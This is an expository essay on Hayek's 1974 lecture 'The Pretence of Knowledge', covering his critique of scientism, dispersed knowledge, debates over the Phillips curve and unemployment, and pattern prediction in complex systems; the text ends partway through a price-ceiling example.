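# Hayek's "The Pretence of Knowledge" and his critique of scientism

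## The 1974 lecture and what Hayek meant by scientism

The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek gave his lecture *The Pretence of Knowledge* in Stockholm on 11 December 1974, the day after he received the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences. He argued that economists had done harm by copying the outward methods of physics. Physicists can usually measure the factors they have reason to think important, but economists often can't, and Hayek thought that much of his profession treated factors as important because they could be measured. Governments then acted on the resulting theories as if they knew far more than anyone did. He called the habit of mind behind this "scientism", and took the word and a good part of the argument from essays he had written during the Second World War.

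Hayek, who was born in Vienna in 1899, was 75 when he gave the lecture and had held posts in London, Chicago and Freiburg. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Friedrich Hayek*, he had also worked as a statistician from 1927 to 1931, so he had professional experience of measurement before he criticized it in the lecture.

### The occasion

Inflation was accelerating in 1974, and Hayek told his audience that economists had recommended the policies responsible. "As a profession we have made a mess of things," he said. With these policies, Western governments had tried for about thirty years to keep unemployment low by keeping aggregate demand, or total spending on goods and services, high. They did this through their budgets and the supply of money and credit. Hayek thought the theory behind this was false, and his rival account of unemployment is the lecture's main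 illustration.

The prize dates only from 1969, as Caldwell (2016) notes in *Hayek's Nobel*. Hayek shared it with the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, with whom he disagreed about how to deal with inflation. When the *New York Times* announced the award, Myrdal was calling for wage and price controls and petrol rationing, while Hayek said that bringing inflation down would require a temporary rise in unemployment.

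Hayek wrote the lecture in about two weeks, during a trip to Japan. He could work that fast because, as Caldwell says, not much in it was new. His first title was "The Dangers of the Scientistic Error", and he had used a variant of the final title in lectures in Virginia in 1961. The haste shows a little, because Hayek only asserts several steps that he had argued for at length elsewhere. The editors of *Economica*, the London School of Economics journal that he had once edited, seem to have had a similar impression. They offered to print the lecture but said they would prefer a revised version and sent him five points to consider, and Hayek then withdrew it.

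Myrdal responded more bluntly in December 1976, after Milton Friedman had won the prize. He wrote in a Swedish newspaper that economics was too "soft" a science for such an award, that awarding the prize had become a political act, and that he regretted accepting his own share. He had been one of the people who pushed for an economics prize. Hayek had also objected to the prize, saying at the 1974 banquet that he would have advised against creating it.

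### The definition

The lecture's definition of scientism comes from "Scientism and the Study of Society", an essay that *Economica* printed in parts between 1942 and 1944 and Hayek reprinted in *The Counter-Revolution of Science* (1952). Hayek defined scientism as a "mechanical and uncritical application of habits of thought" to subjects other than those in which people formed the habits. He took the word from French usage. He did not object to natural science in its own field, and he called scientism unscientific in the strict sense because its adherents choose a method before they have looked at what they are studying.

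To show that the habits don't fit, Hayek describes how natural scientists work. He says they begin by distrusting appearances. Our senses sort things by look, taste and feel, but a tasteless white powder may be any one of several substances, and ice and water are the same substance. So scientists replace this sorting with one based on how things behave towards each other. Measurement and mathematics are essential to this because the new categories consist only of relations. Natural scientists treat what people believe about the world as a starting point to correct.

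A student of society can't treat beliefs that way, because beliefs are a large part of the subject matter. An ordinary hammer and a steam hammer have nothing in common except the purpose people think they can use them for, and no list of physical properties would pick out all hammers and only hammers. Economists likewise study money as something people accept as payment, not as small metal disks. And anything people think will cure them counts as a medicine when explaining why they buy it.

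Hayek argued that if farmers believe the soil will bear nothing until someone performs a rite over it, that belief matters as much to the social scientist as any true law of nature, and the only relevant question is whether people hold it and act on it. That seems too strong. The belief explains when the farmers plant, but the chemistry of the soil still determines how much they harvest, and a bad harvest moves prices whatever anyone believes. This objection does not refute the more modest claim that only what people know or believe can motivate their actions, which is all his argument requires.

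Hayek also limited his claim to conscious action, in which a person chooses between options, though his critics sometimes overlook this limit. He left the spread of contagious disease, heredity, nutrition and the age structure of a population to the methods of natural science, even though they all concern human beings in groups.

### Building a whole from its parts

Hayek argued that social scientists can treat beliefs as facts and still do more than report opinions, because the beliefs that cause social events are distinct from people's theories about those events. When buyers change their minds about a commodity, its price moves. They may also have a theory about why the price moved, and that theory may be nonsense. An economist has to take the buyers' opinion of the commodity as given but can reject their explanation of the price.

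The social scientist then works out what follows when many people act on such opinions at once. Hayek called this the compositive method, which explains a social whole by building it up from the beliefs and actions of individuals. The Mises Institute's *The Methodology of the Austrian School Economists* traces the approach to Carl Menger, who founded the Austrian school, to which Hayek belonged, in the nineteenth century.

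Hayek's simplest example is how a footpath forms in wild, broken country. The first walkers each look for the easiest way across. Each walker makes the ground slightly easier to cross, so the next is slightly more likely to follow the same route. After a while there are a few clear tracks and nobody uses the other routes. The walkers chose their steps deliberately, but no one decided that there should be a path or where it should run. This explanation is convincing even to people who have never watched a path form, because they know how they would pick their own way, but it doesn't predict the course of any particular path.

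According to Hayek, the only kind of problem for a theoretical social science is explaining order that nobody planned. If somebody had planned all the order in society, there would be nothing to explain beyond the planner's psychology.

### Objectivism, collectivism, historicism

Hayek sorted the mistakes of scientism under three names, each the reverse of something in his own method.

Objectivism is the attempt to study people without using what we know about minds from having one. Hayek's target was behaviourism, and he argued that no behaviourist does this consistently. A consistent behaviourist could not record how people react to a red circle, since "red circle" is already a human way of grouping stimuli. The experimenter would have to describe only light of a certain frequency falling on certain points of the retina. Hayek also classed as objectivism the tendency to measure things because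 they are measurable, and estimates of what a society "could" produce from its resources. He said such an estimate assumes a single mind that has mastered everything everyone knows and can make them all act on it.

Hayek used "collectivism" here to mean a method rather than a political programme. It is the habit of treating "the economy", "capitalism" or "a class" as a given object, like a stone or an animal, whose laws one can find by watching how it behaves as a whole. Hayek replied that nobody has ever observed an economy. People observe many transactions, and "the economy" is a rough popular theory about how these are connected. An investigator who starts from the economy in order to deal only in hard facts is therefore starting from a popular theory.

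Hayek used historicism, the third name on the list, for the belief that history obeys laws of development, so that one kind of society must give way to the next. Marx and Auguste Comte are among his examples. The name is an odd one for the list, since historians usually present their approach as the opposite of natural science. Hayek compared history to a garden plot left to the weeds. One can explain why a particular plot ended up with certain plants in certain places, using physics, chemistry and biology together with facts about the soil and the sun. But there is no science of how garden plots get covered with weeds, and no reason to expect a science of how feudalism turns into something else.

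In the 1974 lecture, Hayek relies mainly on the charge of collectivism. Few of the economists he was addressing can have been strict behaviourists or have believed that history moves through fixed stages. But the theory he attacked connects aggregate demand with total employment, and both are the kind of wholes he had warned against thirty years earlier.

### The engineers

The second part of *The Counter-Revolution of Science* traces the habit to the École Polytechnique in Paris, which the revolutionary government founded in 1794 to train engineers. Hayek blamed the outlook that some students and admirers of the great scientists there took away, not the scientists themselves, who mostly left social questions alone. An engineer works from a blueprint towards a single end, with known materials and full control of a small project, and it is tempting to think that a whole society could run the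 same way.

Henri de Saint-Simon was an aristocrat and failed speculator who entertained the professors of the École polytechnique at dinner. In 1803 he proposed that a "Council of Newton" of twenty-one scholars and artists should direct the work of all mankind, and that anyone who disobeyed should be treated "as a quadruped". In 1817 he hired Auguste Comte as his secretary. The École had expelled Comte, who later founded sociology. Within a few years the two were describing a society in which public decisions would depend on scientific demonstration instead of anybody's will.

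Hayek tells this entertaining story with some malice, but the fact that an idea had an eccentric early champion is not evidence against it. He granted that collectivism as a method and collectivism in politics are logically distinct, though he thought the political kind would lose its intellectual basis without the other. He still needed to explain why any attempt to build an economy from a blueprint must fail.

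### Dispersed knowledge

The reason is dispersed knowledge, which is knowledge of particular circumstances that is spread across many people and that no single mind holds. *Reason, scientism, and methodology* traces the idea to a 1937 essay in which Hayek asked how people who each know different things could ever form plans that fit together. The article presents his essays on scientism as growing out of that question. The best-known statement of the idea is "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945).

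Hayek's example there is tin. Suppose that tin has become scarcer somewhere in the world, because someone has found a new use for it or a source of supply has failed. The people who use tin don't need to know which. Its price rises, and each of them economises in the way that suits their own workshop: one switches to a substitute, another redesigns a product, and a third pays the higher price because nothing else will do. The substitutes then become scarcer and more expensive, and people who have never bought tin adjust too. Almost none of them know what started it, yet the result is roughly what a planner with complete information would have wanted, even though nobody had that information.

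Hayek thought planners could not solve this by collecting more data, because much of the relevant knowledge never gets into a data set. In *The Counter-Revolution of Science* he contrasts the engineer, who knows which material is best for a job, with the merchant, who knows where to get some of it quickly and cheaply this week. Hayek wrote that a central authority will usually not know who has such knowledge, or even whether it exists. Prices register what people know and want, but "by no means faultlessly".

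A market that works in this way is his leading case of a spontaneous order, which arises from many people's actions without anyone designing it. Language is another example, and the footpath is a small one. Hayek thought the phrase "man-made" misled people into inferring that human beings can remake money and markets at will because they made them. The inference fails because nobody planned these institutions. Hayek claimed that we can't assume deliberate control would do as well as a spontaneous order. He didn't go as far as saying that an undesigned order can't be improved, which would be an equally bad inference, and he allowed that people who understand such an order may influence it by adjusting the institutions around it.

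### Had he got natural science wrong?

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel made the most damaging criticism in a 1952 review of the book, arguing that Hayek's contrast depended on a false picture of the natural sciences. Hayek's friend Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, had already argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (first printed in *Economica* in 1944 and 1945) that all theoretical sciences share one method. Scientists propose a theory, deduce what it rules out, and look for that.

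Popper could use a thought experiment from Hayek's own scientism essay. Hayek had asked physicists to imagine that they could see inside atoms but could not experiment on lumps of matter. They would have to build models of how atoms combine, could hardly ever predict a precise outcome, and could never confirm a model by controlled experiment, although observations might still disprove it. Hayek meant to show how strange social science would look to a physicist, but Popper saw this as an ordinary description of science, including physics.

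Hayek had already published a partial reply. Near the start of the essay, he warned that he was describing what scientists believed they did, because social scientists had copied that belief, and that this was "not necessarily the same thing" as what scientists did. The charge of scientism can therefore stand even if the belief was mistaken, since people can slavishly imitate a mistaken belief. But the warning does not defend the claim that natural and social science differ in kind, which requires the belief to be accurate.

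Hayek came round to roughly that view himself. In the preface to his *Studies in Philosophy, Politics and Economics* (1967), he wrote that Popper had taught him that natural scientists did not do what most of them said they did, and that this greatly narrowed the gap between the natural and social sciences. He kept attacking scientism only because so many social scientists were still imitating the mistaken account of natural science. By then he had also changed how he divided the sciences. His 1955 essay "Degrees of Explanation", excerpted on Contemporary Thinkers' *philosophy of science* page, opens with the complaint that discussions of scientific method had taken almost all their guidance from classical physics. That complaint leads easily to the view that physics, with its few variables, is the special case, and that the real divide is between simple and complex subjects. In the Nobel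 lecture, Hayek groups "much of biology" with economics and praises Popper's test for telling science from non-science.

Scholars disagree about how deep the change went. The economist Terence Hutchison distinguished an early Hayek, who followed his mentor Ludwig von Mises in holding that the basic truths of economics need no testing, from a later Hayek, who followed Popper. According to the Mises Institute account, Hayek drifted towards Popper but made no clean break. O'Shea (2020), in *Hayek's Spiritual Science*, argues that Hayek still agreed with Mises on the essential point, that purposeful action is a starting assumption and not a finding, and quotes Hayek as calling the difference between Mises and Popper "comparatively small". The passage about the atoms is also evidence against a clean break, since Hayek already accepts there that observation can refute a social theory.

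Hayek's argument had changed by 1974. In the wartime essay, the problem was the kind of facts social science studies. Hayek wrote that even if physiologists one day reduced every thought to a physical process, students of society would be in "no better position", because they would still have to explain actions by what things mean to the people acting. In the lecture, the problem is that there are too many facts for anyone to find them all. Hayek says that if someone could collect them, working out a prediction should be fairly easy "with the help of modern computers".

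## How measurable quantities displace real causes: inflation and unemployment

Economists who can't collect all the facts have to work with the recorded ones. Hayek complained that they had then forgotten the others, and he blamed this for the inflation of 1974.

### Better evidence for a false theory

Economists can measure total employment and total spending, but nobody can measure how far each wage is from the level at which everyone looking for that kind of work would find it. Hayek thought such gaps in wages and prices were the main cause of unemployment. Economists who accept only quantitative evidence will never find support for this cause, so they leave it out without refuting it, which amounts to assuming in their calculations that it has no effect. Hayek concluded that there may be better "scientific" evidence for a false theory than for a true one.

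This is correct, and statisticians know a version of it. If an analysis omits a cause that moves together with one it includes, it will attribute some of the omitted cause's effect to the included one. But the argument establishes only a possibility, because an unmeasured cause may not exist. To show that economists had rejected a true theory, Hayek needed separate reasons to believe his own. He offered qualitative ones, saying that each step relied on "facts of everyday experience" that few people would question.

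Hayek called the theory that ties total employment to aggregate demand false, but he admitted that it was probably the only theory of unemployment with strong quantitative evidence. Caldwell takes this evidence to mean the official employment statistics and the national income accounts.

Hayek's own theory is that unemployment comes from a mismatch between how demand is divided among goods and how workers are divided among the industries that make them. Wages and prices would correct this by rising where labour is short and falling where there is too much of it, but Hayek thought that monopolies and government price fixing usually prevented them from adjusting.

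### Two industries

Suppose an economy makes only shoes and furniture, and each industry has 50 workers. Meeting customers' demand would take 40 workers in shoes and 60 in furniture. If wages don't change and nobody switches industries, ten shoe workers will be unemployed and ten furniture jobs will be vacant, even though total demand is high enough to employ all 100 workers.

The government now raises spending by a quarter, evenly across both industries. Demand rises to 50 workers in shoes and 75 in furniture, so everyone has work. A statistician who sees only the totals records that spending rose by 25 per cent and employment by 11 per cent, which looks like a success for the theory. But furniture now has 25 vacancies instead of ten, and ten shoe workers hold jobs that depend on the extra spending. If those ten had moved to furniture, all 100 would have had work at the original level of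 spending.

The statistician is right that the extra spending created ten jobs. Hayek never denied that this happens in the short run, but he argued that the jobs would not last.

### Why the jobs need more inflation

The furniture makers have orders for 75 workers' output and only 50 workers, so they bid up wages and raise prices. Once wages and prices have risen by a quarter throughout the economy, the higher spending buys only as much as before, and the ten shoe workers are unemployed again. The government can keep them in work by raising spending by another quarter, but prices will catch up again. If firms and workers expect this and raise prices in advance, spending has to grow faster than they expected, so inflation has to accelerate.

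Hayek himself emphasized that new money reaches some industries before others. He set this out most fully in "Full Employment, Planning and Inflation", a 1950 essay reprinted in *A Tiger by the Tail* (1972). If new money is spent first on buildings and machines, demand for builders rises before the builders have spent their wages on anything else, and it stays "a step ahead" of demand elsewhere as long as new money keeps arriving. Workers move into building, and when the new money stops, they are in the wrong industry. On this account, the policy adds a new mismatch to the old one, and unemployment ends up higher than if nobody had tried to reduce it.

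In the lecture, Hayek said that such jobs last only while the quantity of money keeps growing at the same rate, "or perhaps" only while the growth accelerates. A few lines later he dropped the "perhaps" and said, without further argument, that unemployment is bound to return as soon as inflation stops accelerating. He repeated this stronger claim in 1981, when 364 economists protested against Margaret Thatcher's policies. In a letter headed *Beating inflation key to recovery*, he replied that Keynesian advice had produced "a structure of employment that can be maintained only by accelerating inflation".

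The outcome then depends on what makes workers change industries. In the 1950 essay, Hayek argued that expansion slows them down. People think in terms of money wages, so someone who still earns the usual wage in a declining trade has little reason to leave, even if rising prices have made that wage worth less. The necessary moves are put off until the expansion ends, and then they all have to happen at once. He said this was only probable. The American economists Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow thought the reverse was "clear from experience": workers move more because there are jobs elsewhere than because there are none at home. Neither side gave figures. If Samuelson and Solow were right, holding spending down in the shoe-and-furniture economy would leave the shoe workers where they are.

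### The Phillips curve

Hayek does not mention John Maynard Keynes, the Phillips curve or any macroeconometric model in the lecture. He did not need to name Keynes, whom he had criticized by name since the 1930s and whose followers had made managing total spending standard policy. Economists had built the Phillips curve and the models on the correlation he was attacking, and both fit his description of it well.

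The curve comes from Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage Rates*, which appeared in *Economica*, the journal that had printed Hayek's essay on scientism. Phillips plotted British wage growth against unemployment for 1861 to 1913, averaged the years in groups and fitted the equation

$$y + 0.900 = 9.638\,x^{-1.394}$$

where $y$ is the yearly percentage change in wages and $x$ is the percentage unemployed. By this equation wages rise by almost 9 per cent a year when unemployment is 1 per cent, by just under 3 per cent when it is 2 per cent, and not at all when it is about 5.5 per cent. He then compared the curve with data from after the Second World War. Once he allowed wages to respond to unemployment with a delay of seven months, the points for 1950 and for 1953 to 1957 fell almost exactly on a line fitted to Victorian and Edwardian data.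 Assuming that productivity grew by 2 per cent a year, he estimated that prices would be stable with a little under 2.5 per cent unemployed. He called his conclusions tentative and made an exception for years when import prices rose very fast.

In *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*, Samuelson and Solow (1960) tried the same with American figures and at first saw "points all over the place". From the more regular periods they guessed that stable prices would require 5 to 6 per cent unemployment, and that 3 per cent unemployment would mean 4 to 5 per cent inflation. They called the resulting curve a "menu of choice" but warned that it described only the next few years and that policy itself might shift it.

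Scholars disagree about how many people ignored the warning. According to Humphrey (1986), economists widely read the Phillips curve as a stable and lasting menu of policy choices. In *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, Forder reviewed what people wrote about the 1960 article in the decade after it appeared and found that they did not see it as advocating inflation.

The article itself also fits poorly with Hayek's description of his opponents as believing that only total spending counts. Samuelson and Solow argued that totals are often not enough to identify the cause of an inflation, and that economists may have to look at separate industries. They discussed Charles Schultze's theory, close to the shoe-and-furniture economy, in which demand shifts towards some industries and raises prices there, while prices elsewhere fail to fall. They also recommended helping workers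 to move.

The official American figures for 1969 to 1975, which come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, look bad for any fixed menu.

| Year | Consumer price inflation (%) | Unemployment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 1970 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| 1971 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| 1972 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 1973 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| 1974 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| 1975 | 9.1 | 8.5 |

The 1969 figures are not far from what Samuelson and Solow had guessed. By 1975, inflation and unemployment were both much worse than anything on their curve. In the meantime, though, the government had controlled wages and prices from 1971 to 1974, which held inflation down for a while and then released it, and the price of imported oil had roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. Phillips had made an exception for jumps in import prices. The table therefore shows that the tradeoff between inflation and unemployment shifted, but it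 can't identify the cause.

### Expected inflation

Two economists had predicted that it would move, and their reason had nothing to do with workers being in the wrong industries. Phelps (1967), in *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time*, built a mathematical model in which the curve shifts up by one point for each point of inflation that people expect. In symbols,

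$$\pi = f(u) + \pi^e$$

where $\pi$ is inflation, $\pi^e$ is expected inflation, and $f(u)$ falls as unemployment $u$ rises and is zero at some level $u^*$. With Samuelson and Solow's rough numbers, 3 per cent unemployment brings 4.5 per cent inflation while people expect stable prices. Once they expect 4.5 per cent, the same unemployment brings 9 per cent, and after that 13.5. Only at $u^*$ does inflation stay where it is.

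Milton Friedman independently reached the same conclusion, arguing mostly in words. When spending rises unexpectedly, prices go up before wages do. Employers find labour cheaper and hire more of it, while workers, who still expect the old prices, think the pay on offer is good. When they notice that their wages buy less than they expected, they ask for more, and unemployment returns to what Friedman called its natural rate. That rate depends on factors such as minimum wages, unions and how easily people hear about vacancies. Friedman added that nobody knew how to estimate it accurately, which is consistent with Hayek's view.

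Hayek, Phelps and Friedman all concluded that a government can hold unemployment down for good only with accelerating inflation. But the long-run trade-off disappears in Phelps's model even though all labour is alike and nobody can be in the wrong industry. The accelerating inflation of the 1970s is therefore no evidence for Hayek's mismatch theory in particular. Phelps also did not oppose managing demand. He asked how a government should trade lower unemployment now against higher inflation later, and his answer depended on how much the society cares about the future.

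When inflation stops rising, Friedman expects unemployment to return to the natural rate, perhaps after a spell above it while people still expect the old inflation. But Hayek thinks unemployment has to go higher and stay there until workers have left the jobs that inflation drew them into.

The history of expected inflation also supports part of Hayek's argument, though he didn't apply it to this case. Expected inflation mattered a great deal but is harder to measure than actual inflation. Phelps suspected that earlier studies had found only a weak effect of inflation on wages because they used actual inflation as a substitute for expected inflation, and "a very poor" one. So an easily measured figure took the place of an important cause. Theorists brought expected inflation back into the analysis, and at least one of them used equations to do so.

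### Lucas and the large models

A macroeconometric model is a system of equations for a whole economy, with coefficients that economists estimate from past statistics. Hayek thought algebra was a great help in describing how the parts of a market depend on one another, but he objected to the "vain search for quantitative or numerical constants" to put in the equations. He rejected the excuse that this search had only just begun, because William Petty, whom he called the founder of econometrics, was an older colleague of Newton's.

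Robert Lucas made a more exact objection two years after the lecture. As Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) explains, he took his motivation from Friedman and Phelps. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, wrote the standard model as

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ includes the government's policy, $\theta$ is the list of estimated coefficients and $\varepsilon$ is chance. To compare two policies, economists put different values of $x$ into the model and keep $\theta$ the same. But $\theta$ summarizes how people decide what to spend, invest and charge, and they decide partly by what they expect the government to do. If the policy changes, $\theta$ changes too, and the comparison says nothing about what would actually happen.

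Consumption was his first example. Friedman's theory says that people spend according to the income they expect over the long run, so how much of an extra pound they spend depends on whether they think more will follow. A coefficient estimated when most changes in income were temporary will therefore be wrong for a change that people expect to last.

Lucas thought the models forecast well in the short term because forecasters seldom used figures from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and adjusted them by hand when recent errors all went one way. These practices keep forecasts close to events, but an economist who believed the coefficients were constant would have no reason to follow them.

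Hayek complained that the models left out causes nobody could measure. Lucas argued that even a perfectly estimated model that included every relevant cause would fail if its coefficients came from a time when people expected a different policy. His remedy also differed from Hayek's. He wanted models that derive behaviour from people's aims and expectations, and macroeconomists built many of them over the next thirty years.

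### Can anyone measure the mismatch?

Hayek said that statistics could never show how far actual wages and prices were from the ones that would clear every market. That seems right, but a mismatch has other effects that can be measured, and the economist David Lilien looked for one in his 1982 paper *Sectoral Shifts and Cyclical Unemployment*. He measured how unevenly employment grew across American industries each year and found that unemployment was high when growth was uneven. He concluded that unusual shifts between industries had caused most of the swings in unemployment in the 1970s, but not those of the 1960s. If Lilien was right, measurement had shown that Hayek's explanation held for the 1970s, the decade in which he was speaking.

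Katharine Abraham and Lawrence Katz answered Lilien in *Cyclical Unemployment: Sectoral Shifts or Aggregate Disturbances?* (1986). They pointed out that a general fall in spending also makes employment growth uneven, because recessions always hit some industries harder than others. They used vacancies to separate the two explanations. In the shoe-and-furniture economy, the mismatch leaves ten vacant jobs for ten unemployed people. If instead spending falls until each industry needs only 40 workers, twenty people are unemployed and there are no vacancies. Abraham and Katz measured vacancies by the volume of help-wanted advertising and found that they fell when Lilien's unevenness rose. This suggests a general fall in demand, and Hayek's mismatch seems to play a smaller part in ordinary American recessions than he supposed.

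The depression of the 1930s is even harder for Hayek to explain. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, and it is hard to name an industry that was short of labour. Paul Krugman raised another objection in his 1998 article *The Hangover Theory*. He argued that if unemployment rises in a slump because workers have to leave the industries that make capital goods, such as machines and buildings, it should also rise in the boom, when workers have to move into those industries, but it doesn't.

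Hayek's explanation of how the slump began, according to White (1999) in *Hayek's Monetary Theory and Policy*, was that the British and American central banks did harm between 1925 and 1929 by trying to keep the price level stable when it should have been falling. He was more open to expansionary policy in a deep slump than his reputation suggests. In the 1950 essay, he accepted that monetary expansion "can be only beneficial" when resources of all kinds are idle, but added that such a state is exceptional. Caldwell reports that about six months after the lecture, Hayek allowed that a severe, self-feeding deflation called for expansionary policy. Hayek's daughter and daughter-in-law remembered him ending the lecture with the words "we must not allow deflation to go too far", but the published text contains nothing like this.

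The concession weakens Hayek's argument somewhat, because a government now has to know whether it faces a general slump, for which higher spending is the right cure, or a mismatch, for which it is the wrong one. It can find out only by counting the idle workers and the vacancies in each industry, which the lecture does little to encourage.

Scheall (2014), in *A Hayekian Explanation of Hayek's "Epistemic Turn"*, argues that Hayek moved from technical economics to philosophy around 1941 partly because his theory of booms and slumps had disappointed him, since its tools were too simple for the subject. If that is right, it is odd that in 1974 he presented a version of the same theory as the "correct explanation".

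### After 2008 and after 2021

The phrase came back after the 2008 financial crisis. In *Macroeconomics after the Crisis* (2010), Ricardo Caballero of MIT accused his colleagues of a "pretense-of-knowledge syndrome". He was criticizing the kind of model that grew out of Lucas's critique, in which households and firms plan ahead and all markets fit together. He thought economists had come to confuse their precise knowledge of the model with knowledge of the world, and he wanted them to explore many more approaches before refining that one. Hayek had accused economists of trusting whatever they could measure, while those Caballero criticized trusted whatever followed from their assumptions, so economists can evidently make the same mistake with a completely different method.

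Many macroeconomic models now include households with very different incomes and savings, and some include several industries. Veronica Guerrieri and colleagues (2021), in *Monetary Policy in Times of Structural Reallocation*, studied an economy much like the one with shoes and furniture, where demand moves from one industry to another and wages don't easily fall. They concluded that the central bank should let inflation go above its target for a time, even though unemployment is high. So Hayek's diagnosis doesn't by itself imply his policy.

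The pandemic provided a real case, as people stopped going out and bought goods instead. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard (2025), in *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, attributed most of the rise in inflation from 2021 to higher commodity prices and shortages in particular industries. They found that an overheated labour market mattered little at first but more later. *The Drivers of Post-Pandemic Inflation* (2024), by Domenico Giannone and Giorgio Primiceri, concluded that the main cause was unexpectedly strong total demand. Economists with far better data than anyone had in 1974 still disagree about how much of an inflation comes from total demand and how much from its distribution, which gives some support to Hayek's modesty about measurement.

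What happened next fits his theory of unemployment less well. American inflation fell from 9.1 per cent in the year to June 2022 to 3.0 per cent in the year to June 2023, and unemployment was 3.6 per cent in both months. Hayek had said that substantial unemployment would inescapably return once inflation stopped accelerating. A defender could say that Hayek was talking about thirty years of expansion, and that two years are too few to draw many people into the wrong jobs. That may be so, but he did not indicate how long it takes.

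## Complex systems and the prediction of patterns

Hayek thought economists could use a theory of the market to predict what kind of thing will happen, but seldom when or how much. His argument starts from a classification of scientific problems by Warren Weaver, an American mathematician who directed the Rockefeller Foundation's grants for research in the natural sciences.

### Billiard balls and the price of wheat

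In *Science and Complexity*, Weaver (1948) called predicting the path of one ball on a billiard table a problem of simplicity. It has few variables, and nineteenth-century mechanics can solve it. The same theory applies to more balls, but the calculation is much harder with two or three and unmanageable with ten or fifteen. With millions of balls on a huge table, the problem gets easier again, provided it doesn't concern a particular ball. A physicist can calculate how many balls hit a stretch of rail each second, or how far a ball rolls on average between collisions. Weaver called this disorganized complexity. A gas is the standard example, since its pressure is the average effect of its molecules hitting the walls.

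The averages work only because the balls move at random. Weaver imagined lining them up along one rail and sending them all straight across the table. They would never collide, and statistics that assumed random motion would be useless. He used the term "organized complexity" for systems with many parts whose connections matter. For example, two substances can have molecules that are mirror images of each other, and one may be poisonous while the other is harmless. Weaver also put the price of wheat in this class.

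Some human affairs are cases of disorganized complexity, and Weaver counted life insurance among them. An insurer doesn't know when any one customer will die, but it knows quite accurately how many will die in a year. The calculation depends on the deaths being mostly unconnected, so an epidemic can make it wrong.

Hayek's view that averages are inadequate for explaining a market rests on the same point. In the shoe-and-furniture economy, unemployment depended both on the totals and on which industry ten of the workers were in, whereas the pressure of a gas stays the same if ten of its molecules swap places with ten others.

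Hayek adopted Weaver's distinction but not his optimism. Weaver wrote that science had to learn to deal with organized complexity over the next fifty years, and he expected it to succeed. He put his hopes in electronic computers and in mixed teams like those that had worked out how to protect Atlantic convoys during the war. The problems he listed for them included how far it is safe to depend on supply and demand. When Hayek spoke in Stockholm, a little over halfway through those fifty years, he said there were "absolute obstacles" to predicting specific events in fields of organized complexity.

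### Measuring complexity

In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), an essay for a volume in Popper's honour, Hayek proposed measuring the complexity of a kind of pattern by the smallest number of elements an example must have to show all the characteristic features of its kind. An orbit needs two bodies, while money needs at least three people, such as a baker who wants shoes, a shoemaker who wants fish and a fisherman who wants bread. No two of them can make a direct exchange that suits both, so each has a reason to accept a good only to trade it for another. Hayek thought that the laws of physics are surprisingly simple by this measure, and that patterns in living things and societies need more elements.

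The minimum number of elements is a clear measure, but it doesn't capture what makes prediction hard. Fifteen billiard balls are harder to deal with than several million, and three is not a large number of people. The price of wheat is hard to predict because of how buyers and sellers are connected and what each of them knows, and the measure includes neither.

In the same essay, Hayek argued that statisticians cope with large numbers by removing the complexity. They record how often each property occurs and treat the elements as if nothing systematic connected them. He said that someone who studied a population of computers statistically, for example, would learn little about their behaviour without knowing the programs they run.

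This is a fair criticism of averages, but statisticians can also record connections. Wassily Leontief, who won the economics prize the year before Hayek, had spent decades compiling tables of how much each American industry buys from every other. Some averages also remain reliable in a society full of connections. Since the 1850s, statisticians in many countries have found that poorer households spend a larger share of their income on food. Hayek needed the narrower claim that totals and frequencies aren't enough to show how the parts fit together.

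### The rug and the ball game

A model may still rule some things out even if nobody can find the values of all its variables. Hayek argued in *Degrees of Explanation* (1955) that explanations and predictions can be more or less specific, and that a scientist may be able to explain only the principle on which something works. By 1964 he was calling a forecast based on such an explanation a pattern prediction, which states that a certain kind of structure will appear without saying what its individual elements will be.

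Hayek gave the example of telling a visitor that the rug in his study has a pattern of diamonds and meanders. The visitor can go in and check this, even though Hayek has not specified the sizes, colours or arrangement of the shapes.

In the lecture, Hayek gave the example of a ball game between a few players of roughly equal skill. He said that if we knew each player's attention and the state of their heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, we could probably predict the result. We can't find these things out, so we can't predict who will win. But anyone who knows the rules of various games can soon tell which one is being played and what sort of moves to expect.

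Hayek thought Darwin's theory of evolution was probably the best scientific example of pattern prediction. It doesn't predict which species will appear next, but it rules out a good deal. He wrote that biologists would regard it as refuted if horses suddenly began to give birth to foals with wings. Philosophers of science have since become interested in models of this kind. *Hypothetical Pattern Explanations in Economic Science* (2018) relates Hayek's idea to their distinction between a model that is explanatory and one that explains a specific event.

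Hayek's ball game example leaves out probabilistic forecasts, which are more specific than predicting a pattern but less specific than predicting the final score. A bookmaker who doesn't know which team will win can still offer odds, and after a few seasons anyone can check whether the teams given a 70 per cent chance won about 70 per cent of the time. Hayek avoided the issue by making his players equally skilled. Economic forecasters can also give probabilities without knowing every particular circumstance.

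### Algebra without the numbers

Hayek valued algebra, which is well suited to pattern prediction. An algebraic equation describes a class of patterns, and each set of numbers substituted for its letters gives one pattern in that class.

Hayek cited Vilfredo Pareto, a founder of mathematical economics, on whether economists could calculate actual prices. Pareto had worked with equations that would give the price of every good if one knew all the data, but he had called it "absurd" to suppose that anyone could. Hayek found the same idea in the Spanish schoolmen Luis de Molina and Juan de Lugo, theologians who wrote that the "mathematical price" of a thing depended on so many circumstances that only God could know it.

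A price ceiling shows how much the algebra can do by itself. Suppose that at a price $p$ buyers want $a - bp$ units of a good and sellers offer $c + dp$, where $b$ and $d$ are positive, so that a higher price puts buyers off and attracts sellers. The two amounts are equal at the market price

$$p^* = \frac{a-c}{b+d}$$

If the government now forbids sales above a price $k$ that is lower than $p^*$, the shortage is what buyers want at $k$ minus what sellers offer:

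$$(a - bk) - (c + dk) = (b+d)(p^* - k)$$

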